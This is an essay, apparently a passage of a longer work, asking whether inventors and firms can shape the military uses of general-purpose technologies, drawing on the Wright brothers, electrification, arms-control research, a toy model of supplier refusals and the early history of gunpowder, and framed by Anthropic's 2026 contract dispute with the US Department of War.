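# Can the Originators of a General-Purpose Technology Shape Its Military Uses?

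## What it means for an originator to shape military use

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is used across most of an economy and keeps improving for decades. Armies use it too, and the people, firms and governments that first make it work often have views on what armies should do with it. Some of them try to turn those views into limits. Historians, economists and political scientists have mostly studied only parts of the question of how often they succeed, and by what means. In 2026 it also became the subject of a public dispute between the US government and one of the leading AI companies.

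Some originators seek military buyers from the start. In January 1905 Wilbur and Orville Wright wrote to their congressman to offer the US government a flying machine, suited among other things to "scouting and carrying messages in time of war". The War Department took the letter for the work of a crank, according to *The First Airplane Offer* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2002), and the Wrights were left without a buyer. Anthropic, by contrast, had a buyer that wanted more than the company was willing to sell. In February 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted a contract allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and held out for exceptions covering mass surveillance inside the United States and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved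 (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026).

### General-purpose and dual-use technologies

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, attribute three properties to such technologies. They are pervasive, meaning that many industries use them as an input. They have a built-in potential for technical improvement. They also have "innovational complementarities," which means that improving the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it.

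Electricity is the usual example of complementarity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came once each machine had its own motor, which required better machine tools and a different way of distributing power through the plant. In an early version of *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use this history to argue that armies, like factories, get most of the benefit of a general-purpose technology only after making many other changes.

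Dual-use technologies are a wider class than general-purpose ones. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, European Union law counts as dual-use any item, including software and know-how, that can serve both civil and military purposes. Some writers extend the term to any technology with a good intended use and a harmful unintended one. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) adopts that broad sense and traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s. The narrower civil-and-military sense is more useful for studying what armies do. Every general-purpose technology is dual-use in that narrower sense, but many dual-use technologies, such as nuclear fission, are not general-purpose. According to Ding and Dafoe, fission transformed strategy through a small set of military applications, chiefly the bomb.

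Gunpowder, chemistry, aviation and computing are the obvious historical cases for studying originators, but scholars disagree about which of the four were general-purpose technologies. Computing has the strongest claim, though Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, say that the electronic computer clearly was not one in 1950 and clearly was by 1990, with no sharp line between. Ding and Dafoe, in the published *Engines of power* (2023), leave out aircraft because aircraft propulsion has a limited variety of applications, though they acknowledge in an earlier version that others, such as the economist Vernon Ruttan, include aircraft. Bekar and colleagues trace the disagreement to two definitions, one for technologies that *have many uses* and one for technologies that are merely *widely used*. An airplane meets only the second, because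 it does one thing, moving objects and people through the air, but much of the economy uses it for that.

Sources differ on which technology qualifies in the case of chemistry. In a blog post, *General purpose technologies*, Haskel (2012) reports the historian David Edgerton's view that chemistry as a whole does. Rosenberg (2009), in *Chemical Engineering as a General Purpose Technology*, applies the term to the engineering discipline instead. Gunpowder probably has the weakest claim of the four because it had few civilian uses, among them blasting rock in mines and making fireworks.

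All of this also applies outside the military cases. Mokyr (2006), in a review of the book *Economic Transformations*, asked why ships should be on the list of general-purpose technologies if screws, pulleys and ball-bearings are not. Two researchers used patent data to question whether even electricity qualifies, and *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) responded with data on energy productivity in Swedish industry. An OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes that generative AI, the newest candidate, appears to have all the defining characteristics.

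It seems best to follow Bekar and colleagues in treating generality as a matter of degree. An originator who wants to prevent one use of a narrow technology has to persuade or refuse only a handful of makers and buyers, but for a widely used technology that number grows to thousands, most of whom the originator has never met. Gunpowder and aircraft are therefore still informative about AI even if they fall short of the definition, but success in restraining a narrower technology should count for less as a guide to a broader one.

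### Who counts as an originator

An originator is the person, firm or state that first makes a technology workable and that, for a time, knows more about it or can do more with it than anyone else. Most of the originator's influence presumably depends on this temporary lead.

The originators of a general-purpose technology are hard to identify. Bekar and colleagues point out that commercial electricity needed the dynamo, the alternator, the rotary converter and the transformer, and that no single one was the critical invention. The technology also changes over time. What people called an electronic computer in 1945 had changed by 1950 and again by 1955. So there are usually several originators, each with some control over part of the technology, and an originator who leads in one decade can have little role in the next.

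Originators also differ in what kind of actor they are. The Wrights were independent inventors, while Anthropic is a firm. A profession can be an originator, as when chemists collectively know how to make something that nobody else can. A state can be one too. Ding and Dafoe cite historical work on how the US Army Signal Corps helped develop the transistor, which made an army one of the originators of modern electronics.

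These actors want different things, and sometimes one actor wants several. The Wright brothers wanted to give the United States the first chance at their machine, but they also wanted to sell it. Wright (1905) told his friend and fellow experimenter in June, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, that the brothers would have been ashamed to offer it abroad without giving their own country a chance, but that their consciences were clear because Washington had already turned them down. By then they had proposed a scouting machine to the British War Office, on 1 March, according to a note to another letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*.

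Managers, engineers and investors within a firm may disagree. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) notes that some AI firms cite the ethical worries of their employees or financial backers as a reason not to compete for defence work. Professions and states can also disagree. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025), scientists argue for "civil clauses", which commit a university to research for civilian purposes only, while the German government at the time had promised to remove obstacles to joint civil and military research.

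Two papers address who ought to decide how the military uses a technology. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats the 2026 dispute as one about authority, specifically whether a private company may withhold its service from the state for uses the state has determined to be lawful. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) credits Anthropic for resisting but argues that a company's own rules cannot replace democratic governance. Whether an originator *can* shape military use is separate from whether it *should*, so someone who thinks the state was right in 2026 can still want to know if the company's refusal had any effect.

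### The levers, and what they might move

An originator has at most three ways to shape military use. Intention is what the originator wants, such as Wilbur Wright's wish that his own country get the first chance at the airplane. A norm is what some wider group considers unacceptable, such as the military research that civil clauses would prohibit in a university's statutes. Control is what the originator can physically, legally or contractually withhold.

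The Wrights had every form of control, since they held the machine, the know-how and the patent rights. Their 1905 letter offered the government either finished machines at a contract price or everything they had learned, plus a licence, so that it could continue the work on its own. If the Army had taken the licence, the Wrights would have sold their control along with their invention, and they do not seem to have minded that prospect. A state's control is different, as in the EU rules summarised by EUR-Lex, which require a firm exporting a listed dual-use item to get official authorisation and tell the authorities who will use the item and for what.

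Anthropic publishes what it calls a constitution, a document describing the values and conduct it wants its models to have, but its control over military use came from a contract. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* records that the company told a reporter that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. The two limits in dispute were terms of the contract, according to Fortune (2026).

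In each case, it is worth checking four separate outcomes that the originator's levers might have affected. Whether the army got the technology is too crude a test, because nearly every originator in history would fail it.

An originator can affect *whether* a military use happens at all. Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance was of this kind, since he called it incompatible with democratic values and named no conditions under which it would become acceptable. An originator can also affect *when* a use happens. The US Army could have begun talking to the Wrights in 1905 but declared an interest only in 1908. Originators can try to influence *who* uses the technology, too. By Amodei's account, Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This was meant to affect which militaries could use Claude, and did nothing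 to reduce military use of AI in general. Finally, an originator can affect *the terms* of use, for example through a contract that lets a defence ministry use a model for planning and intelligence work but not to run a weapon without human involvement.

Different parts of the same refusal can aim at different outcomes. Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was about when and on what terms they should be used. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, but that present AI systems were too unreliable to power them, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving their reliability. If such weapons arrive in ten years with the safeguards he asked for, it would be a mistake to count this part of the refusal as a failure.

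### The counterfactual problem

An originator shaped a military use if the armed forces acted differently than they would have if the originator had not cared, but no one can observe what they would have done in that case.

When a military use never happens or happens late, the originator's restraint might be the reason, but the technology might also have worked too poorly or cost too much, or the officers in charge might not have seen its value. The Wrights were eager to sell the Army an airplane, so restraint does not explain the three years it went without one. If they had been pacifists who refused to discuss military uses with anyone, the Army might well have acquired its first airplane in about the same year, and a biographer might have attributed the delay to their pacifism.

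A delay in military use is easier to mistake for restraint by the originator when the technology is general-purpose, because slow uptake is normal for such technologies. For much of its first century, the steam engine only pumped water out of mines. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s. Ding and Dafoe, who give both examples, expect military effects to take decades too. An early period without military use is therefore likely even if the originator does nothing, and only a delay well beyond the usual one is evidence of restraint.

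Because the uses of a general-purpose technology are so hard to foresee, originators may also form their views about the wrong ones. The Wrights' letter mentions scouting and carrying messages but not bombing. An originator can get exactly the military use it intended and still have no influence on the uses that turn out to matter.

The opposite error is to conclude that the originator had no effect because a use went ahead. Before the dispute, the US military was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, so a simple tally would suggest that the military got what it wanted. Yet the contracts had never included the two uses that Anthropic ruled out. It is unclear whether leaving them out changed anything. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, the exceptions had not been a barrier to the adoption of its models. This may mean that the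 limits worked and hindered the military little, or that the department had not yet wanted to use Claude for either purpose, in which case the limits had so far constrained nothing.

Even where a refusal clearly bound a supplier, it may have bound only that one. In the same statement, Amodei promised a smooth transition to another provider if the department chose to drop Anthropic. Substitution, in which another supplier or the military's own work replaces a supplier that refuses, can give the armed forces the same capability without the originator's involvement. The effect of the refusal then depends on how long the replacement took and how good it was.

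### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence gets round all of this, but some kinds cover for the weaknesses of others.

Theory provides a baseline for how long military adoption would take without the originator's influence. If there are good general reasons to expect adoption to take thirty years, a ten-year gap needs no further explanation, and the originator deserves no credit for it. Theory cannot show that any particular originator did anything to shape military use.

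Comparisons across many technologies come closer to a controlled test. A scholar can compare two technologies that the same armed forces adopted in the same period but that differ in the respect being studied, as Ding and Dafoe do with electricity and the submarine. The weakness is in the choice of cases. Scholars of military innovation tend to study weapons, and a pattern that holds for missiles and submarines may not hold for a technology found in every office. Ding and Dafoe observe that one systematic review of sixty military innovations, which drew on 73 books and articles, does not mention electricity.

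Case histories are good at establishing motive and sequence. In a reply that survives, the War Department told the Wrights that their machine did not appear to have reached "the stage of practical operation". That reply explains much of the Army's delay, and a statistical comparison would not have uncovered it. But a case history cannot show how typical it is, and four cases over about a thousand years are a small sample.

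Cases where companies have turned military customers away are closer to an experiment, since a refusal has a date and outsiders can watch what the customer does next. But *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* finds little research beyond anecdotal case studies on how far ethical concerns keep AI firms away from defence work. The anecdotes are also likely to favour well-publicised refusals, because firms that quietly never bid or quietly drop their objections don't make the news.

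Contracts and usage policies, the written rules on what customers may do with a supplier's AI models, show precisely what the supplier forbids. They provide much less evidence of what customers do, especially when the models run on classified networks, as some of Anthropic's did. Export controls are the best documented. The European Commission must report every year on the number, value and destination of the exports that authorities approve, and on the requests they refuse. But a refused licence proves only that a sale was blocked, and determining whether an army went without the technology requires evidence of what it bought or built instead.

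## What theory predicts and what comparisons across weapons find

### Military and economic selection

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*, has also made what is probably the strongest case that originators cannot matter. He developed it as an academic studying technological determinism, the view that technology shapes societies more than people shape technology. He restated it in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, while working at Google DeepMind. Dafoe argues that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through" the door a new technology opens, in reply to opponents of determinism who say that the technology itself forces nobody to do anything.

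He concedes that any community can decide for itself whether to use a new technology, but argues that a community that wants its way of life to last needs resources and must defend them against neighbours who want them too. Once one group gains an advantage from the technology, the others must adopt it or lose ground to that group, whatever the inventor wanted. This can happen without a war, because leaders can imagine losing one and prepare for it, much as an aircraft designer tests a wing in a wind tunnel instead of crashing a plane.

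Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account Japan lost the technology, although historians dispute how far the retreat went. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in steamships with cannon, demanded trade, and promised to return with more ships. Within about fifteen years a revolution had replaced the regime, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. If Dafoe's account is right, the shoguns controlled gunmaking far more tightly than any modern firm controls its product, yet their restrictions lasted only until a stronger foreign power confronted Japan.

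Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion, so competition between states speeds adoption. They also observe that states rely overwhelmingly on technology invented abroad. This is a problem for originators because most of the armies that use an invention belong to foreign governments, which the inventor can't vote for or easily lobby.

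Dafoe states several of the argument's limits. Competitors have to be able to reach one another, and Japan could hold out for so long partly because it is an island. He also thinks that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though warnings about falling behind an adversary can still influence domestic politics. Scale also matters, because researchers who study decisions closely tend to conclude that individuals and ideas shaped the outcome, while those who study centuries tend to conclude the opposite. Dafoe thinks each group can be right at its own scale.

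Selection also acts only on differences that affect who wins. A state could probably give up mass surveillance of its own citizens without losing a war because of it, but it is much less clear that it could give up fully autonomous weapons if its rivals had good ones. Of the two exceptions Anthropic wanted in its contract, the one on surveillance therefore has better prospects under this theory.

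Most importantly, this argument is about whether a military use eventually happens. An originator could still affect when it happens, who develops it first and on what terms. Even in Dafoe's own example, the delay was about two centuries.

### Social shaping and Collingridge's dilemma

A later generation of sociologists and historians, known as social constructivists, rejected determinism altogether. They reconstruct how particular people made decisions, including those that led nowhere. They find that early on nobody knew what the bicycle or the airplane would eventually look like, and that groups with competing visions fought over the design. If they are right, originators matter a good deal, because they are present while the design is still being argued over.

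The two camps are partly answering different questions. Competition may force every serious army to fly without determining which aircraft it flies or who must approve dropping a bomb. Early choices can also become hard to reverse, because switching is expensive once people have put money and training into one design. Historians call this effect technological momentum. Dafoe accepts that momentum exists but suspects that scholars exaggerate it. He thinks the path a technology took was usually the most practical one, and that early investment in another would not have changed much.

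Military historians have mostly stayed out of this debate. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that they can fall into determinism without noticing. The warning also applies to readers of weapons case histories, because a story that runs from an invention to its use in battle will seem inevitable to them if they already know about the battle.

Even if early choices matter, the originator still has to know which ones to make. David Collingridge described this difficulty as a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can yet tell what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

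Early predictions about a technology's military uses can be badly wrong, as they were for electricity. Ding and Dafoe collect predictions from the decades around 1900, when experts and popular writers expected electricity to produce war-winning weapons, such as shells that delivered electric shocks and rays that destroyed whole armies. None of these materialised. Electricity changed war mainly through communications, lighting and the control of guns. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who did as much as anyone to electrify the US Navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", according to Ding and Dafoe. If electrical engineers had campaigned in 1890 for a ban on death rays and won it, the ban would not have changed how militaries used electricity.

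One possible way around the dilemma is to change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up those that make others safer. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which somebody could have invented before the car. But he doubts this can often work, because whoever is steering has to find two technically viable paths and foresee the consequences of each, including the further inventions it will lead to. Collingridge's more modest advice was to prefer decisions that can later be reversed. For an originator, this would favour a renewable contract over a permanent licence, and would count against publishing anything that cannot be taken back.

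### Slow adoption and the originator's window

Collingridge's dilemma is worse for general-purpose technologies because their harm takes so long to appear. Ding and Dafoe call the effect of such a technology on armed forces a "general-purpose military transformation". They expect it to be broad, with many modest improvements instead of one decisive weapon, and to take decades. They also expect much of it to come through civilian industry, which produces more weapons as it becomes more productive and supplies the engineers, equipment and technical standards that the military needs. The armed forces with the strongest civilian industry behind them should therefore gain the most.

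Electricity fits the description well. Dreadnoughts, a new type of battleship in the early twentieth century, could hit distant targets because electrical range-finding and communications let one control point direct all of a ship's heavy guns. Dates assembled by Ding and Dafoe show that such changes were slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900 but still had only a patchy global network by 1914. Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their ships.

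The length of these delays depends on which events one counts as the start and end. Ding and Dafoe also list the electric firing of guns, which the British navy introduced in the early 1870s, and they count the US Army's electrically powered miniguns of the 1950s and 1960s as the end of the same process. A gap of that kind is weak evidence of how slowly armies adopt useful technology, and the evidence on radio is more convincing.

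Ding and Dafoe compare Britain with Russia to test whether civilian industry makes the difference. The Russian military was keen on electricity. It sponsored research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms, and in 1904 it pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign suppliers for critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. When the First World War cut off imports, Russian industry could not make the missing equipment. At the Battle of Tannenberg, where the Germans captured 100,000 Russian soldiers, one of Russia's two main armies had just 25 telephones, and the Germans could listen in on detailed marching orders.

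Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, to check whether Russia was simply worse at everything. The gap there was much smaller. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some of them as good as any foreign boat, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant boats in total, and one class of Russian submarine sank eight in 1916–17. General poverty or an officer corps resistant to change should have held back submarines too. The comparison is imperfect because submarines also ran partly on electricity, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that Russia had relied on Germany for submarine engines. It also covers only one pair of countries. Still, it is decent evidence that an army cannot exploit a general-purpose technology on its own.

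This should give civilian originators some leverage. The US Army's coastal forts are a small example. Before 1898 the army preferred direct current for all its electrical projects, while civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Running separate systems became so expensive that the army adopted the civilian standard, which industry had chosen for its own reasons. But this was a technical matter on which the army had little to lose by yielding.

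But the leverage belongs to the industry as a whole, and hardly ever to a single firm. An army that needs thousands of electricians can do without any particular one. Shortly before the war, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills could earn $100. The army had trouble keeping its electricians because of this gap, and only a great many conscientious objectors could have had as large an effect.

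An originator's lead rarely lasts the thirty years that adoption can take, so slow adoption also gives it less time to persuade governments or write rules than it might seem. Hertz died in 1894, six years before the British fleet had wireless. By the time a military wants a general-purpose technology in quantity, there are usually many suppliers, and the originators may be retired, bankrupt or dead. Originators have the most control early on, when most of the uses they could refuse have not yet been requested. An early lead is therefore most useful for establishing something that will outlast it, such as a technical standard or a professional rule.

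AI may be different in this respect. Ding and Dafoe suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its gestation could last until around the 2050s. That now looks slow, because the US military was already using Claude in its operations by early 2026, little more than three years after chatbots of this kind became popular. Ding and Dafoe could reply that using a tool is very different from reorganising an army around it, which is what took so long with electricity. They also cite some evidence that the wait for economic benefits has shortened from one general-purpose technology to the next. If it has, originators gain an advantage that Hertz never had, because the military wants their technology while they are still ahead.

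### The trade-off between competence and control

Private companies now do most of the innovation in military AI. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that a state wants these companies to be both highly competent and under its control, but cannot maximize both. Experts who work without interference are more inventive, but they may decline to build what the state wants, or may sell it to a rival. Strict supervision reduces those risks but makes the experts less useful.

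Johansen and Kruck distinguish four ways a state can handle this. It can rely on building capacity or on making rules, and it can do either by command or by cooperation. They argue that the choice of combination depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intense the rivalry with other powers is.

| Mode of control | What the state does | Technological change | Geopolitical competition | When it prevailed in the US |
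|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative capacity-building | Pools its own resources with those of private experts | Moderate | Moderate | 1990s |
| Soft regulation | Leaves companies largely to their own guidelines | Strong | Moderate | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Centralised capacity-building | Builds expertise in-house so as to need companies less | Moderate | Strong | Mid to late 2010s |
| Hard regulation | Relies on companies but binds them with strict, enforceable rules | Strong | Strong | Early 2020s |

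Fast technological change pushes a state towards rules, because its officials cannot keep up with the experts and have to buy from them. Rivalry pushes it towards command, because it becomes less willing to tolerate companies with their own priorities. No arrangement lasts, because the state has to give up something it wants under each one, and its dissatisfaction leads to the next reform.

To test this, Johansen and Kruck trace American policy on autonomous weapons. They measure rivalry partly by military budgets. The United States spent about thirteen times as much as China in the 1990s, seven times as much in 2010 and 3.7 times as much in 2015. They measure technological change by patents, computing power and the language of policy reports.

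Originators had the most say during the period of soft regulation. Google set up an internal AI ethics board when it acquired the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Experts from OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook and Google helped an advisory board draft recommendations to the Pentagon on the ethical use of AI. The companies developing the technology thus helped write norms for the military itself, although the military could ignore advice more easily than a contract.

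As rivalry with China grew, the Pentagon tried to build more of its own AI capacity, and in 2018 it created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to coordinate the work. The results disappointed nearly everyone. The private sector was better at attracting talent, and the new bodies had unclear or limited mandates. In-house work was a poor substitute for the industry, at least in those years, though the government could presumably still replace one reluctant company with another.

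By the early 2020s the US government was spending more on AI contractors and regulating them more strictly. It banned the export of advanced AI chips to China over the objections of American producers. Johansen and Kruck point out that party politics explains this sequence poorly. The hands-off approach began under George W. Bush and continued into Barack Obama's first term, while the effort to centralise peaked under Donald Trump, whose party would be expected to oppose it.

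The theory calls for caution because it rests on four periods in one country, and the authors had to judge whether each driver was "strong" or "moderate" in each period. They rate technological change in the mid to late 2010s as moderate, chiefly because the number of AI patents stopped rising. Yet researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If those years count as a time of strong change, the theory would have predicted hard regulation several years before it arrived.

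If the theory is roughly right, an originator's influence depends a good deal on circumstances outside its control. A firm with rare expertise can set terms when its government feels safe. When the government feels threatened, it needs the firm just as much but is far less willing to let the firm decide anything. The trade-off also gives the firm some protection, because a government that puts too much pressure on its best experts will end up with worse technology. The amount of protection depends on how many other firms can do the work.

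### How many suppliers have to refuse

A toy model shows why the number of suppliers matters. Suppose that any one of *n* suppliers could supply the technology for some military use, and that each refuses with probability *p*, independently of the others. The military goes without only if all of them refuse, which has probability *p*ⁿ. If each supplier is 80% likely to refuse, the chance of blocking the use is 80% with one supplier, 41% with four, and 11% with ten. The 80% figure is illustrative, not an estimate of how real companies behave.

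The three levers act on different parts of the formula. An originator's intention changes only its own *p*. A norm raises *p* for every supplier and also makes their refusals correlated, because people who share a profession or read the same open letter tend to reach the same decision. Control reduces *n*. The table shows the chance that the military goes without the technology under different assumptions.

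| Assumption | 1 supplier | 4 suppliers | 10 suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refuses with probability 80%, independently | 80% | 41% | 11% |
| One supplier is certain to refuse, the others as before | 100% | 51% | 13% |
| A norm raises every supplier's probability to 95% | 95% | 81% | 60% |
| Each stays at 80%, but half the time all decide as one | 80% | 60% | 45% |

If an originator with nine competitors were certain to refuse, the chance of blocking the use would rise from 11% to 13%. Persuading the nine to refuse would raise it far more, and so would keeping the number of capable suppliers down. With two suppliers instead of ten, the chance would be 64%, without any supplier becoming more likely to refuse. For an even chance of blocking the use, each of ten suppliers would have to refuse with a probability of about 93%, and each of a hundred with a probability of more than 99%. This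 is why, as noted earlier, a broad technology is harder to restrain than a narrow one.

In the last row, each supplier is exactly as willing to sell as in the first row, yet the chance that ten suppliers block the use is four times as high. Coordination therefore helps originators even when it makes no individual supplier less willing to sell. However, firms that refuse together may also give in together.

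The model leaves out a great deal, most importantly the state's power to compel suppliers. Suppose a government facing unanimous refusal can force some supplier to comply with probability *q*, whether by legal order or by threatening the firm's other business. The chance of blocking the use then falls to *p*ⁿ(1 − *q*). *q* probably rises as *n* falls, because a government with fewer suppliers to choose from has more reason to coerce one. If the state can override a sole supplier half the time, that supplier's 80% chance of blocking the use becomes 40%. Control still helps the originator in this example, but less than it would without coercion.

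Money also affects whether firms refuse. Each firm that drops out leaves a bigger contract for the rest, which makes the last few less likely to hold out. The military can ask again the next year, too. If four suppliers decide afresh each year, a 41% chance of blocking a use for one year falls to about 7% for three years in a row. A state can sometimes do the work itself, which amounts to adding a supplier that never refuses.

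Finally, the model covers only whether a use happens. If a replacement arrives two years late and works badly, the formula still counts it as a failure for the originator, even if the originator wanted only a delay. The formula also omits suppliers who agree but set conditions.

### Arms control across many weapons

Unlike suppliers, governments can bind one another. If two rivals both give up a weapon, neither gains an advantage, and the pressure Dafoe describes eases. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines when the nature of a technology allows such agreements. It covers 24 armament technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons, and splits some by period, giving 29 cases.

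They code each technology on two dimensions. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. They judge it by the technology's physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, how military and civilian users deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo vessel, but many military drones look like civilian ones. The second is integration, or how widely the technology spreads through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Integration depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, and they score it separately for the military and civilian sectors.

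Each dimension creates a different problem for a treaty. If military and civilian versions look alike, a state needs intrusive inspections to catch cheating. If the technology is widespread, inspectors checking one weapon will see many other things the host wants to keep secret. Easily distinguished niche technologies have neither problem, and the superpowers reached agreements on long-range missiles once these fell into that group. Niche technologies that are hard to distinguish, such as nuclear weapons, require intrusive inspections, but those inspections reveal few other secrets. When a technology is widespread but easy to distinguish, states tend to rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. The worst case is a technology that is both widespread and hard to distinguish, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone".

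Military aircraft count as widespread but distinguishable from civilian ones, and states have signed agreements that limit them with restricted monitoring. Chemical weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian chemistry, but only specialised military units use them, and states accepted an intrusive inspection regime. Cyber weapons are both widespread and hard to distinguish from civilian technology, and governments have considered limits on them but agreed on none. Of the technologies whose histories bear most on AI, cyber weapons are the most similar to it and have the worst arms control record.

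The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier or harder to tell apart over time. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as its missiles, so the Americans demanded inspections, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites, while the missiles had moved into underground silos. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and limits followed. Military and civilian satellites were easy to tell apart when states signed the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, but by the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons stalled over that problem even as the same two governments signed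 a missile treaty in June 1979, so poor relations between Washington and Moscow cannot easily explain why only one negotiation succeeded.

Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 of the 29 cases, but they did the coding themselves, and some of it is debatable. They give chemical weapons and post-1953 biological weapons the same scores, with low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. Yet they put chemical weapons among the technologies where inspections can work and biological weapons in the dead zone. A reader could not have predicted from the scores alone which of the two would get a working inspection regime.

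They also exclude technologies that merely enable or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors. States gain little from agreeing to limit these, so the absence of treaties would not be evidence for the theory. They write that most of the excluded technologies would have counted as both widespread and hard to distinguish, and that no international agreement limits any of them. AI in general seems to belong with this group, and by the same criteria it would fall in the dead zone. A specific weapon that uses AI might be easier to limit.

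Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth (2022) reach a compatible conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a survey of past attempts to ban or regulate weapons. They argue that success depends on whether a limit is feasible and whether states want it, which in turn depends on how horrible the weapon seems compared with its military value. Limits are more likely to succeed when the lines are clear, compliance can be checked, and only a few countries' cooperation is essential. They think a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible but that limits on particular uses may not be. Their survey also considers public revulsion, which Vaynman and Volpe deliberately set aside. A scientist or company with moral authority might have some effect on it.

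Two other comparisons focus more on institutions than on weapons. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues examine agreements on nuclear security, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls, including cases of non-compliance, and stress verification and enforcement. RAND, an American research organisation, compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). Of the four, only nuclear technology involves a scarce physical material that governments could control, whereas encryption is mostly mathematics and code, which anyone can copy.

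All four studies examine what governments did, and developers appear only in the background, if at all. The studies can show which restrictions a developer could hope to see states adopt and enforce, but not whether developers helped bring about the successful agreements or what a developer can achieve when states reach no agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe's rocket case hints that developers might influence how easily military products can be told apart from civilian ones. Missiles and space launchers became easier to distinguish because engineers built them for increasingly different jobs, which unintentionally helped arms control. A developer could deliberately try to make the military version of a product visibly different from the civilian one. This would be difficult with software, since a customer can often turn one version into the other much faster than anyone could once have turned a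 space rocket into a missile.

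## Gunpowder: secrecy and control of ingredients

### What the alchemists wanted

Chinese alchemists discovered gunpowder by accident between the seventh and ninth centuries, while looking for drugs that would prolong life. Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre (potassium nitrate), sulphur and a source of carbon, usually charcoal. When heated, the saltpetre gives off oxygen, which makes the other two burn very fast. In *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu*, a lecture on the invention, Needham (1979) dates what may be the first recorded experiment of this kind to around 650. To turn sulphur and saltpetre into something stable, an alchemist ground up equal amounts of the two, put them in a pot buried up to its rim, and added three charred pods from a soap-bean tree. The pods supplied carbon, although Needham is sure that the alchemist added them for some other reason.

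A later alchemical text, probably from the eighth or ninth century, lists 35 elixirs that its author thought were wrong or dangerous. He wrote that some alchemists had heated sulphur and saltpetre with honey and realgar, an arsenic mineral. The mixture flared up, scorched their hands and faces, and burned down their houses.

This was a warning about accidents. Nothing in the texts Needham describes suggests that the alchemists wanted to keep the mixture from soldiers or thought about soldiers at all. The warning also named the ingredients, so it gave most of a recipe to anyone who wanted to use the mixture as a weapon. About the only lasting trace of the alchemists' intentions is the Chinese word for gunpowder, *huoyao*, which means "fire medicine".

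Needham dates gunpowder's first appearance in a military context to 919. Some historians prefer 904, when troops besieging a city burned down its gate with "flying fire", which a later writer took to mean firebombs and fire arrows. Either date falls perhaps fifty to a hundred years after the ninth-century texts, but those texts are too hard to date for the gap to mean much. One recipe that scholars usually date to 808 could be from as late as the eleventh century.

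Chinese armies had also been making poisonous smoke for sieges since the fourth century BC, and Needham thinks gunpowder grew out of related incendiary mixtures. The armies would probably have discovered gunpowder eventually even if every alchemist had kept it secret. The historian Peter Lorge adds that Taoist texts may have survived better than others, in which case some of the inventors may have been people whose aims nobody recorded.

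### The Song court's secrets and trade bans

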